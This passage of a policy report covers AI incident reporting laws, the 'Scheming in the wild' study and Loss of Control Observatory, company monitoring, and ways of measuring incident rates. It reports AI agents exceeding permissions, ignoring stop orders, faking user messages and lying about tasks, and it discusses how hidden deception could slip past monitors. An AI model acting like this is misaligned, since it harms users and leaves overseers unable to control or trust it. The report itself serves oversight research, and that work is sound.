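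Deciding what to count is difficult, however. A hosting company's servers might refuse thousands of delete commands from agents in a week, and a separate report on each would be useless. Agreeing on legal definitions can also take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents qualify.

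The Institute for Law & AI proposes a way through this in its recommended changes to SB 53. Developers would have to report certain observable events whether or not anyone was harmed:

- unauthorised access to an unreleased model's weights
- a model getting around its developer's controls
- a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own
- damage to critical infrastructure

Developers would also report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety. It is much easier for an engineer to tell whether an agent left its test environment than whether it "materially increased catastrophic risk". The present rule requires a developer to judge the danger before reporting, even though the report is mainly meant to help the state judge it. The proposed rule would clearly require the developer to report the break-in in the example.

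Reports of this kind seem unlikely to overwhelm the state. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The Aviation Safety Reporting System receives about 316 reports a day, or roughly 80 every six hours. AI reports may take longer to examine, and several developers would be sending them, but a small specialist office could probably cope. It might not if a similar rule applied to every company that uses an AI agent.

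A broader duty could give companies a reason not to look for problems, since they can only report what they find. The Institute would therefore also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without this requirement, the developer with the best monitoring would file the most reports and might look the most dangerous.

Deadlines involve a similar trade-off, between speed and detail. A report after two days can still prevent a second incident, but engineers may not yet know what caused the first and may be busy stopping it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report after the emergency. California's rules allow 15 days for the first report and don't require a second, so they don't ensure that reports are either fast or detailed.

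### Failures outside the largest developers

Laws aimed at frontier developers leave out most of the organisations that build and use AI. Matias and Zhang argue that this gap matters more as smaller models improve. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a *worm*, a program that spreads itself from one machine to another. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread.

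A company that releases an *open-weight* model, one that anyone can download, usually can't see what people do with it. If a small business runs such a model and its agent attacks another firm, the developer may never hear about it. The business will know, but it isn't a frontier developer, so it has no duty to report the attack under California's or New York's law. Matias and Zhang recommend extending the duty to the whole supply chain, from the developer to the companies that build and run agents. They would also base coverage on how independently a system acts, which tools it can use and where people use it, as well as on the computing power used to train it.

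Computing power is an attractive measure because it gives a clear number. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) accept that laws need such thresholds but advise legislators to allow for replacing the measure as well as updating the figure. The limit of 10^26 operations may already be too high. The Institute for Law & AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the July break-in exceeded it. The Institute proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, which would cover models below the limit but still leave out the small business.

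Dixon and Frase's answer is a hybrid system, which they set out in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It has three channels:

- *Mandatory reporting*: the law requires certain organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency.
- *Voluntary reporting*: people and organisations outside that duty can report under clear guidelines, to an agency or a professional body.
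- *Citizen reporting*: members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups report what they see.

A central authority would set minimum requirements for all three, so that an analyst could combine their reports. Dixon and Frase based this proposal on their review of other industries. In healthcare, relying on voluntary reports had left incidents out and produced data that nobody could compare. They also propose an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, modelled on the boards that investigate transport accidents.

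Under this system, an investigator could combine a citizen report from the owner of PocketOS with a voluntary one from the cloud provider's engineers. But the voluntary channel would have to be separate from the office that issues fines, or it might receive as few reports as the FAA's own scheme did in 1975.

Gailmard and colleagues also favour a mixture of compulsory and voluntary reporting, but would use existing systems wherever possible. Reports of AI failures in medical devices would go to the FDA, and reports of failures in aircraft would go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. This would save money and put reports in front of people who know the industry. The approach works less well for general-purpose coding agents, which have no specialist regulator.

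### What the laws have produced so far

California has published no figures on critical safety incidents, since its first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. In August 2026 a Cal OES official told state legislators that the July break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee on privacy and consumer protection, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

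If the first summary lists few incidents, it will be hard to interpret. Serious incidents may be rare, the reporting threshold may exclude most of them, or companies may be ignoring the law. Large developers also regularly send Cal OES summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These could help distinguish between the explanations, but they are confidential, and a company that assesses its risks less thoroughly has less to send.

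The EU's wider reading of "serious incident" has led to at least one important report. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI told the AI Office about the July break-in, but not about a May incident in which its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages. The Institute thinks uncertainty about the rules may partly explain the omission.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breaking SB 53's reporting rules, which carry penalties of up to $1 million. He is seeking $2,500 for each violation the state can prove, along with other remedies. The complaint made public OpenAI's own count of more than 80 losses of control. These were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. Even so, the public has learned more about how often agents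 escape control from the lawsuit than from SB 53's reporting system. Bonta argues that the full extent of the violations remains unknown because OpenAI has not been transparent, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI disputes that account. In *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a spokesperson told CBS News that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that every major AI laboratory had identified the same challenge. If other laboratories have had similar incidents, a legal duty to report that applied to all of them would show how OpenAI's record compares.

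State officials have since accepted that the rules are too narrow. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations include wider incident reporting and independent testing of AI models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would also cut the 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours.

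The proposals in California and Congress are not yet law. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted a bill and wants legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would set a national deadline of 72 hours for reporting critical safety incidents. Under three of the bill's four definitions, an incident can qualify without causing harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post.

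## The case for monitoring AI behaviour directly

Even a 48-hour reporting deadline starts only when a company discovers that something has gone wrong. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) says that OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. A stricter deadline would not have made OpenAI report the attack sooner, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

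Supporters of direct monitoring would look for failures in the records AI systems produce as they run. A server can log a refused delete command within a second, but a catalogue built on news reports would never include it. An engineer who counts these refusals can collect many near misses while the faulty agent is still in use.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives some support for direct monitoring. METR scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and on what it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five of the catalogue's cases it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them. However, the catalogue contains only cases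 that somebody found, so an agent that successfully erased its logs would probably not be in it.

### Searching X for misbehaving agents

Outsiders can't read a company's logs, but users often publish pieces of them. When an agent does something alarming, the user may post a screenshot on X. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

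The researchers looked for *scheming*, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning that an agent pursues something its users or developers don't want and hides it. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which requires only one of these two elements, such as openly ignoring an order to stop or lying about having finished a task. Behaviour can count even if it harmed nobody, so many of the study's "incidents" are closer to near misses.

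The search covered posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A post had to mention AI, contain either a word such as "deceive" or a reaction such as "yikes", and include an image or a link to a shared chat. The search found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep doubtful cases, then discarded those that clearly had nothing to do with scheming, which left 183,420.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images of each remaining post and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. Posts without a transcript were supposed to score 0. A score of 5 meant there was clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and an innocent explanation was less plausible. The evidence could still be partial or the behaviour minor. 895 posts, about one in 200, scored 5 or more.

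Many of these posts described the same event. For example, 112 posts, an eighth of the total, were about an agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner repeatedly told it to stop. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. Software grouped posts with similar wording, then merged groups that named the same product and type of action within 60 days. Every group of three or more posts was then checked again. In one group, the software had wrongly merged six different users' reports of Claude deleting data. The final count was 698 incidents.

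The further check also introduced some errors. It counted five posts about Replit as five separate incidents, although the researchers themselves described one as a round-up of several agents' failures and two as later reports of deletions already on the list. One of those deletions matches the code-freeze failure of July 2025, three months before the study period began. A few extra entries make little difference to a total of 698, but the date of a post can be a poor guide to when the event happened.

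The cut-off matters far more.

| Minimum score | Incidents that qualify |
|---|---|
| 5 | 698 |
| 6 | 182 |
| 7 | 30 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the 698 incidents scored 5, the lowest score that qualified, at which the researchers still allowed for "some credibility concerns".

### What the agents did

The one case that scored 8 began when an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the code. The agent then wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not appear to call for anything like this.

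Most cases were smaller. OpenAI's Codex, running in read-only mode, noted the restriction and wrote a file anyway. A Gemini agent meant only to make plans reportedly started a second agent with permission to change the code. For months, the chatbot Grok told a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist.

Most of the harm was limited or reversible, but some cases were more serious. One agent managing cryptocurrency sent about $270,000 worth to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that. Another, at Amazon's cloud business, decided to delete and rebuild a computing environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that incompetence may explain these more serious cases better than scheming does. That distinction matters when using the cases to judge whether more capable agents will deceive people.

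### What the fivefold rise can and cannot rule out

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the study and 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold rise. To check whether this simply reflected more discussion of AI misbehaviour on X, they counted the posts that passed the first screening, which rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449. Negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

If more discussion alone explained the rise, incidents would have increased from 65 to about 111. Chance is also very unlikely to explain the difference. Over the whole period, incidents grew by about 47% a month. The growth was still statistically significant after adjusting for the changing number of posts, at an estimated rate of roughly 27% a month.

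The comparison does not rule out several other explanations. New coding models and OpenClaw came out during the study. Under the study's definition, people whose agents can delete files have much more to report than people who only chat with an AI system. If people ran three times as many agents and each was as likely to misbehave as before, credible incidents would triple without a comparable increase in general talk.

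Posting habits could have changed too. A user who complained in October that an agent had lied, and attached a cartoon, should have scored 0, but by March the same user might have learned to attach the transcript and scored 5. The email deletion that drew 112 posts may also have prompted other people to share similar experiences.

The comparison group is a weak check on this, because more than 99% of its posts did not contain a credible incident. Its growth measures how much people on X chatted about AI misbehaviour, and is little guide to how readily an engineer with evidence of a genuine failure would post it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say they can't separate a greater tendency to scheme from wider use of agents or changes in reporting.

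### The Loss of Control Observatory

The centre has since turned the method into a permanent service, the Loss of Control Observatory. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, and its total reached 1,664 by 9 August, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. In some of the new cases, agents inserted fake user messages into a conversation to make it look as though the user had agreed. One agent wrote a fake order in its user's style to delete a folder of source code.

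The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) and other press reports concentrated on the near-doubling of incidents in July, which followed an unusually quiet June. The rate peaked at 10.5 incidents a day in March, fell to about five in June, and returned to about ten in July. In the 30 days to 7 August it reached a record 11.3, slightly above the March peak. If the 47% monthly growth reported in the study had continued, July would have had more than 50 incidents a day.

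The observatory picks up cases that news-based catalogues would probably miss. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent in Australia that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class so that its owner could have the place. It later apologised but could not put the stranger back. The harm was trivial, but the same behaviour could be dangerous in a hospital's appointment system, so it is useful to detect it before agents are given access to one.

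The OECD's automated monitor recorded the original study of nearly 700 cases as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). It also recorded July's cases, about 300 of them, as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The AI Incident Database's batch for May to July, which Atherton described, was less than half the observatory's count for July alone. The totals aren't directly comparable because the observatory includes behaviour that harmed nobody, which is also its main advantage for early warning.

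The observatory has not yet shown that it can report incidents quickly. Software can collect a post within minutes after it appears, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that governments could respond to a serious case with anything from a meeting with the developer to emergency powers. But the centre published July's figures on 28 August. A monthly count published on that schedule can inform policy but comes too late to help anyone stop an agent while it is misbehaving.

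### Staged, misread and missing evidence

The observatory measures what people post on X, where anyone can post a fake screenshot. The researchers told the scoring model to mark down jokes, advertising and implausible claims, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. They also tested it on 52 posts that two experts had scored. On quadratic weighted kappa, the measure of agreement that MIT used, the experts scored 0.70 with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.77 with their combined judgement.

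That test can't show whether the posts were genuine, because the experts and the model saw the same images, and a convincing fake would probably have fooled both. Links to shared chats are much harder to forge, since they open the conversation on the AI company's own site, but they don't cover most work by coding agents. For a serious case, somebody has to contact the poster and ask for the original logs.

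Posters can also misread what they see. Some cases rest on the model's written reasoning, such as a note that it should conceal something from the user. These notes don't always reflect what produced the model's behaviour, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues give more weight to cases where the agent took an action, such as deleting a folder.

The people who post are also unrepresentative of users as a whole. Most of this year's cases came from software developers, according to Eastern Eye, and many professionals can't publish transcripts because their work is confidential. The researchers reply that a biased sample can still prove that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. They compare the observatory with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts patients' reports of reactions to medicines even though it can't verify each one. They also want the observatory to cover sites such as Reddit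 and GitHub.

Collecting posts from more sites would still miss the deceptions that succeed, because users can only post about a deception after seeing through it. If agents became better at hiding what they did, the number of posts might fall, and the observatory would show an improvement while the danger was growing. To find the successful deceptions, someone has to check the agents' actions against complete records, which are mostly held by companies.

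### What the companies can see

Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automated monitoring at AI companies. Fast classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check requests and answers during a conversation. Slower, more thorough classifiers examine whatever the first layer flags. Other software periodically searches stored logs for patterns that don't show up in a single session, such as an agent that tries a slightly different delete command every day. AINews reports that OpenAI uses its GPT-5.4 model to monitor the coding agents its staff use.

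A company can also search for failures it hasn't thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user was becoming upset. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong and grouped similar cases. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models.

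Some AI failures would be unlikely to reach a newspaper. In one conversation, a user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked ChatGPT where the centre was. ChatGPT named a different earthquake and insisted there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. In another conversation, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that erased entire rows when the user may have wanted to clear only certain cells, and the user lost all their data.

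Sheahan found that GPT-5 detected more real problems, with fewer false alarms, than the older models o3 and o1. Bad behaviour was more common in the test set than in ordinary traffic, so a larger share of the alarms would be false in everyday use. The search also depends on unhappy users. It found some problems that users had apparently missed, but it has little evidence to start from when a user is delighted with harmful advice.

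Monitoring has already led to action in at least one case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that the company released to a limited group of its own staff. The model failed in new ways that the existing safety tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests, without anyone outside the company having to be harmed first.

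Automated monitors still miss many incidents. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, studied incidents in cloud services that run generative AI and found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of them. The monitors probably missed a larger share than that, because the study could not include incidents that nobody noticed. More sensitive monitors would catch more, but they would also send more alerts to staff who already have to check each one. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that companies moved quickly to lock down their agents after the summer's break-outs, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the agents can do.

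### Counting total use

X users don't post about the sessions in which an agent behaved well, so the observatory doesn't know how many sessions there were in total. The companies have records of all sessions, so they can draw a random sample, count the failures and publish the rate, much as OpenAI has published estimates of how many users discuss self-harm.

Suppose a company reviews 10,000 randomly chosen agent sessions and finds five in which the agent got around a restriction. The estimated rate is 0.05%, or about 5,000 cases in ten million sessions. Because the estimate is based on only five cases, the 95% range is wide, from about 1,600 to 11,700.

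Random samples are poor at finding the rarest failures. If reviewers find none in 10,000 sessions, the rate could still be as high as about three in 10,000, or 3,000 cases in ten million sessions. A targeted search like Sheahan's is more likely to find a rare failure but can't show how common it is. A company therefore needs to do both and report the results separately.

### Who may read the logs

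Users may not want anyone to read their conversations for this purpose. The people in the X study had chosen to publish theirs, and the researchers removed usernames before examining the posts. Company logs contain medical questions, trade secrets and messages about third parties. OpenAI's search used only conversations from users whose settings allowed it. This protects users who opt out but biases the sample, since businesses with confidential work probably opt out more often. Replacing names with codes helps, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes still identify the people.

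Companies can monitor some failures without reading conversations. A hosting company, for example, can count the delete commands its servers refuse without knowing what any customer said to an agent. These counts reveal very little about individuals and are easier to compare between companies. They are less useful for harms that consist of words, such as encouragement of self-harm.

The harder objection is that the public has to trust companies to examine their own data and publish what they find. The observatory has called on them to monitor and disclose serious cases. OpenAI has accepted part of the argument. In September 2026 it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and six new cases in which agents had invented data, moved files onto the public internet without permission or hidden their mistakes. According to Wheatley, the company said decisions about how AI advances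 must rest on evidence that people outside the leading laboratories can examine.

OpenAI acted under pressure from outside researchers. Earlier that month, a team led by a group called the Nightingale Collective had revealed that the company's agents had left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, an old German website for software developers. Someone had deleted the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

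Records held by third parties can therefore serve as a check on what companies publish, at least when an agent acts outside its developer's own computers. The agents' posts were easy to notice on the wiki because it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. They would have been much harder to notice on a busy website.

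## Does a rising count mean a rising danger?

Like the Loss of Control Observatory's figures, other incident counts have risen quickly. The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's HAI institute. The OECD's automated monitor, the AIM, recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, when its six-month average was 326.

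*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on testing advanced AI systems, adds the AIID's 149 incidents for 2023 and puts the series under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm". The paper presents the rise as a sign that companies are releasing AI faster than anyone can check its safety. That may be true, but the same figures would appear if AI had become safer and far more people were using it, or if journalists had become more interested in its failures.

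In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the same share did in 2025. But among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey doesn't depend on press coverage, but a firm that uses AI for more tasks also has more chances for something to go wrong.

### What makes up a count

The number of incidents in a catalogue is the product of three quantities:

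recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded.

Suppose people use a coding agent in a million sessions a year, one session in 1,000 ends in lost data, and a catalogue records 2% of the losses. The catalogue will list 20 incidents. The table shows four ways it could list 40 the following year.

| | Sessions | Losses per 1,000 sessions | Share recorded | Actual losses | Recorded incidents |
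|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |
| More use | 2 million | 1 | 2% | 2,000 | 40 |
| A more dangerous agent | 1 million | 2 | 2% | 2,000 | 40 |
| More press coverage | 1 million | 1 | 4% | 1,000 | 40 |
| A safer agent with many more users | 4 million | 0.5 | 2% | 2,000 | 40 |

The right response differs in each case. A more dangerous agent needs repair, while extra press coverage needs no response. If the agent has become safer but gained many users, its developer is doing something right, yet twice as many people have lost their data.

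Even a very incomplete catalogue can show a trend if the share it records stays steady. Mengesha and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between periods more than totals, as long as the collection method stays the same.

There are good reasons to doubt that the AIID's share stays the same. Atherton's batch for August to October 2025 held 101 new incident IDs, and the next two held 108 and 109. These fairly level figures may partly reflect how many reports a small team can edit in a quarter. The following batch rose to 148, partly because of the Kosovo search. It leaves out several agent failures from late July, which Atherton processed after the cut-off.

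A company's fame also affects how many of its incidents are recorded. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and companies' disclosures to investors, links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. It also notes that catalogues built on news reports over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A company's rank by number of incidents therefore partly reflects how many users it has and how much press attention it gets.

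The OECD notes on the AIM's page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Using this share corrects for journalists' growing interest in AI, but not for how much AI is used. A rush of stories about product launches or stock prices would also lower the share, even if AI were causing just as much harm.

Readers can easily overlook these problems, as an example from Abraham and colleagues shows. An AIID blog post stated that deepfake fraud, which uses AI-generated likenesses of real people, was now "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* described the post in a headline as a "study" that found fraud "on an industrial scale".

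### Dividing by use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, looks for an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. Its incident index combines AIID entries on generative AI, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about banned accounts and harmful content. Its usage index combines numbers of users and messages, the volume of text and other data that models process, and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

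The ratio fell no matter which single series Trout and colleagues left out, though the result ranged from 11% to 31% of its 2023 level. This is decent evidence that use has grown faster than recorded incidents. It is much weaker evidence that AI has become safer, because the share of failures recorded may also have fallen. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AIID is missing more and more failures as AI becomes routine and less newsworthy. If the share recorded had dropped to a fifth of its earlier level, that alone would explain the decline.

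The incident index also mixes very different events, such as deaths that led to lawsuits and accounts that Anthropic banned before they did any harm. Only one of the comparisons takes both figures from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports rose 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about an eighth. The true improvement could be larger, since a company that gets better at detecting violations will report more of them.

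Trout works for a company that insures AI, which has a commercial interest in how insurable AI looks. Even so, the report warns that the worst incidents seem to be getting more severe. A falling incident rate could hide this, because a wrong refund and a death each count as one incident.

Self-driving cars allow a better test because US companies have to report certain crashes to the road safety regulator. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 relevant crash reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars' annual mileage rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles over the same period. Reported crashes nearly doubled, but the rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.5 per million miles.

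The mileage for 2025 is the weaker figure. Mengesha and colleagues estimated it by scaling up the miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator, using the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The lower share would give about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and the higher share about 7.5. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the conclusion holds with either estimate.

Abraham and colleagues checked the AIID's monthly count of self-driving-car incidents against the collisions that companies must report to California. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would mean that the two series rose and fell together and 0 that they were unrelated. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for reporting delays, raised it only to 0.20. Part of the mismatch is probably chance, because the AIID had at most four such incidents in any month. Yearly totals might agree better,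 but nobody could have used the monthly figures to tell when collisions in California were rising.

Abraham and colleagues divided the AIID's incidents by the miles driven in California. From December 2020 to November 2024, the raw count was flat and the rate per mile drifted down. A drift at least that large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time, so the data show no sign of growing danger but don't prove that the cars became safer.

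For most AI systems, an analyst has to find a substitute for miles driven as a measure of use. In a study of deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues used the number of stars that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site. After they adjusted for stars and for public interest, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022, about a year before the raw count began to rise sharply. The result held when they varied their model's settings, but every version relied on the stars. A star shows that a programmer noticed a tool, but it is a poor measure of how many fake videos people made with it.

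### A narrower question

The AIID's total covers chatbots, cars, scams and much else, so no single measure of exposure fits them all. Mengesha and colleagues start instead from a *monitoring question* about one kind of harm. It has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The general form is "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

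For self-driving cars, the subject is the cars, the opportunity is a mile driven on a US public road, the risk event is a crash that causes injury or property damage, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Someone who cares more about pedestrians could ask a different question about the same crashes, and writing the question down makes that choice explicit.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. There are four tiers:

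1. *Direct measurement*, from an authoritative source such as compulsory crash reports.
2. *Combined proxies*, where the analyst pieces together an estimate from several partial sources.
3. *Expert judgement*, where no public figures support even a rough estimate but specialists can give a plausible range.
4. *Abstention*, where experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

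The answer warrants only as much confidence as the weakest estimate behind it. The crash reports belong in the top tier, but the mileage is a combined proxy, so Mengesha and colleagues have only medium confidence that the crash rate fell.

Finally, the analyst compares the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per exposure and puts the question into one of five classes:

- *Escalating*: both are rising. This calls for urgent investigation and perhaps regulation.
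- *Mitigating*: exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling. Existing safeguards seem to be working, though they need watching.
- *Concentrating*: exposure is falling but harm per exposure is rising. Fewer people are at risk, and they need targeted protection.
- *Receding*: both are falling, so there may be no need for new measures.
- *Unclassifiable*: the evidence can't establish one or both of the trends.

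"Mitigating" sounds more reassuring than it is, since it describes the self-driving cars, whose crashes nearly doubled. Mengesha and colleagues stress that the classes do not measure the absolute amount of harm, so an already severe "concentrating" harm may deserve more attention than a small "escalating" one. They would also subtract any harm that the AI system prevents, such as crashes that human drivers would have caused on the same journeys.

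### Chatbots and self-harm

Their main example is the number of conversations per calendar year in which a US user seeks support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

No public source gives the number of chatbot conversations in the United States that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from proxies. They first estimated how many people in the country used any chatbot in a given week, based on ChatGPT's published user numbers and its share of web traffic. Their estimate rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI has reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have such conversations. Applying that percentage to the users of all chatbots gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

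Mengesha and colleagues then estimated how often the chatbot responded badly. Based on OpenAI's published test results for successive models, they assumed a failure rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These rates give an estimate of about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations therefore rose by a factor of 4 / 2.4 ≈ 1.67, and exposure by a factor of 12 / 4 = 3. Harm per exposure changed by a factor of

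1.67 / 3 ≈ 0.56,

which means that it fell by 44%. The class is "mitigating", although there were 1.6 million more harmful conversations than the year before.

The incident catalogues give a very different impression of the same two years.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIM | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Individual cases in the AIM, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
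| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of these conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of AIM entries rose almost tenfold. Total harm also rose, but the risk in each conversation did not. The AIID has only two entries for 2024, too few to show a trend even by the rules of Mengesha and colleagues' own search tool, which reports no trend if either period has fewer than three matches.

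Their estimate has weaknesses too. OpenAI's test used "challenging" conversations, so applying its results to all conversations about self-harm probably exaggerates the number that went badly. The test also covered only OpenAI's models, whose share of US chatbot use had fallen to around 60% by late 2025. But even if the other chatbots had not improved at all, the overall failure rate for 2025 would be about 44%, still well below the earlier 60%. To cancel out OpenAI's improvement, the other chatbots would have had to fail in every conversation. The result still depends heavily on OpenAI's figures about its own models.

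Yearly totals also don't show how the harm changed during 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The weekly number must have climbed until July 2025 and then fallen steeply as OpenAI changed its models. 2025 was a worse year than 2024, but by December the weekly number was back to about its January 2024 level, with seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a period.

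Averages over all users can also mislead. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, many of whom use chatbots designed to play a character and agree with the user. The risk to teenagers could have risen while the average fell. Checking this would require separate data on teenagers, which the companies haven't published.

### How sure is "mitigating"?

Mengesha and colleagues express their confidence as weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. To get these, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. For example, this assumption gives a 95% chance that the true number of harmful conversations in 2025 was between 2 million and 8 million. They then drew many random sets of four values from these ranges and classified each set, treating any change of less than about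 5% as flat.

Harm per exposure falls in about 82% of the random draws, rises in 14% and is flat in 4%. A final adjustment then moves weight to "unclassifiable" whenever the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. This adjustment makes the result more cautious, but a reader who mistakes 58.6% for the probability that conversations became safer will think the evidence is weaker than the model implies.

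The weights are no more reliable than the error factors, which are rough guesses. The model also draws harm and exposure independently, even though Mengesha and colleagues calculated the harm from the exposure. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high by the same proportion and the ratio would not change. For the self-driving cars, where they assumed an error of only 10% in the crash counts, the weight for mitigating is 91%.

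### Finding a signal without knowing exposure

Drug regulators often don't know how many patients took a drug, but they can still compare the kinds of problems reported for it with those reported for other drugs. If 10% of all reports about one drug concern liver damage, compared with 2% for other drugs, the difference is worth investigating.

The usual measure is the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR). Here is how it might work for a hypothetical coding agent in a shared database of reports about many such agents.

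| | Reports of deleted data | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | *a* = 20 | *b* = 180 | 200 |
| All other agents | *c* = 40 | *d* = 1,960 | 2,000 |

The formula is

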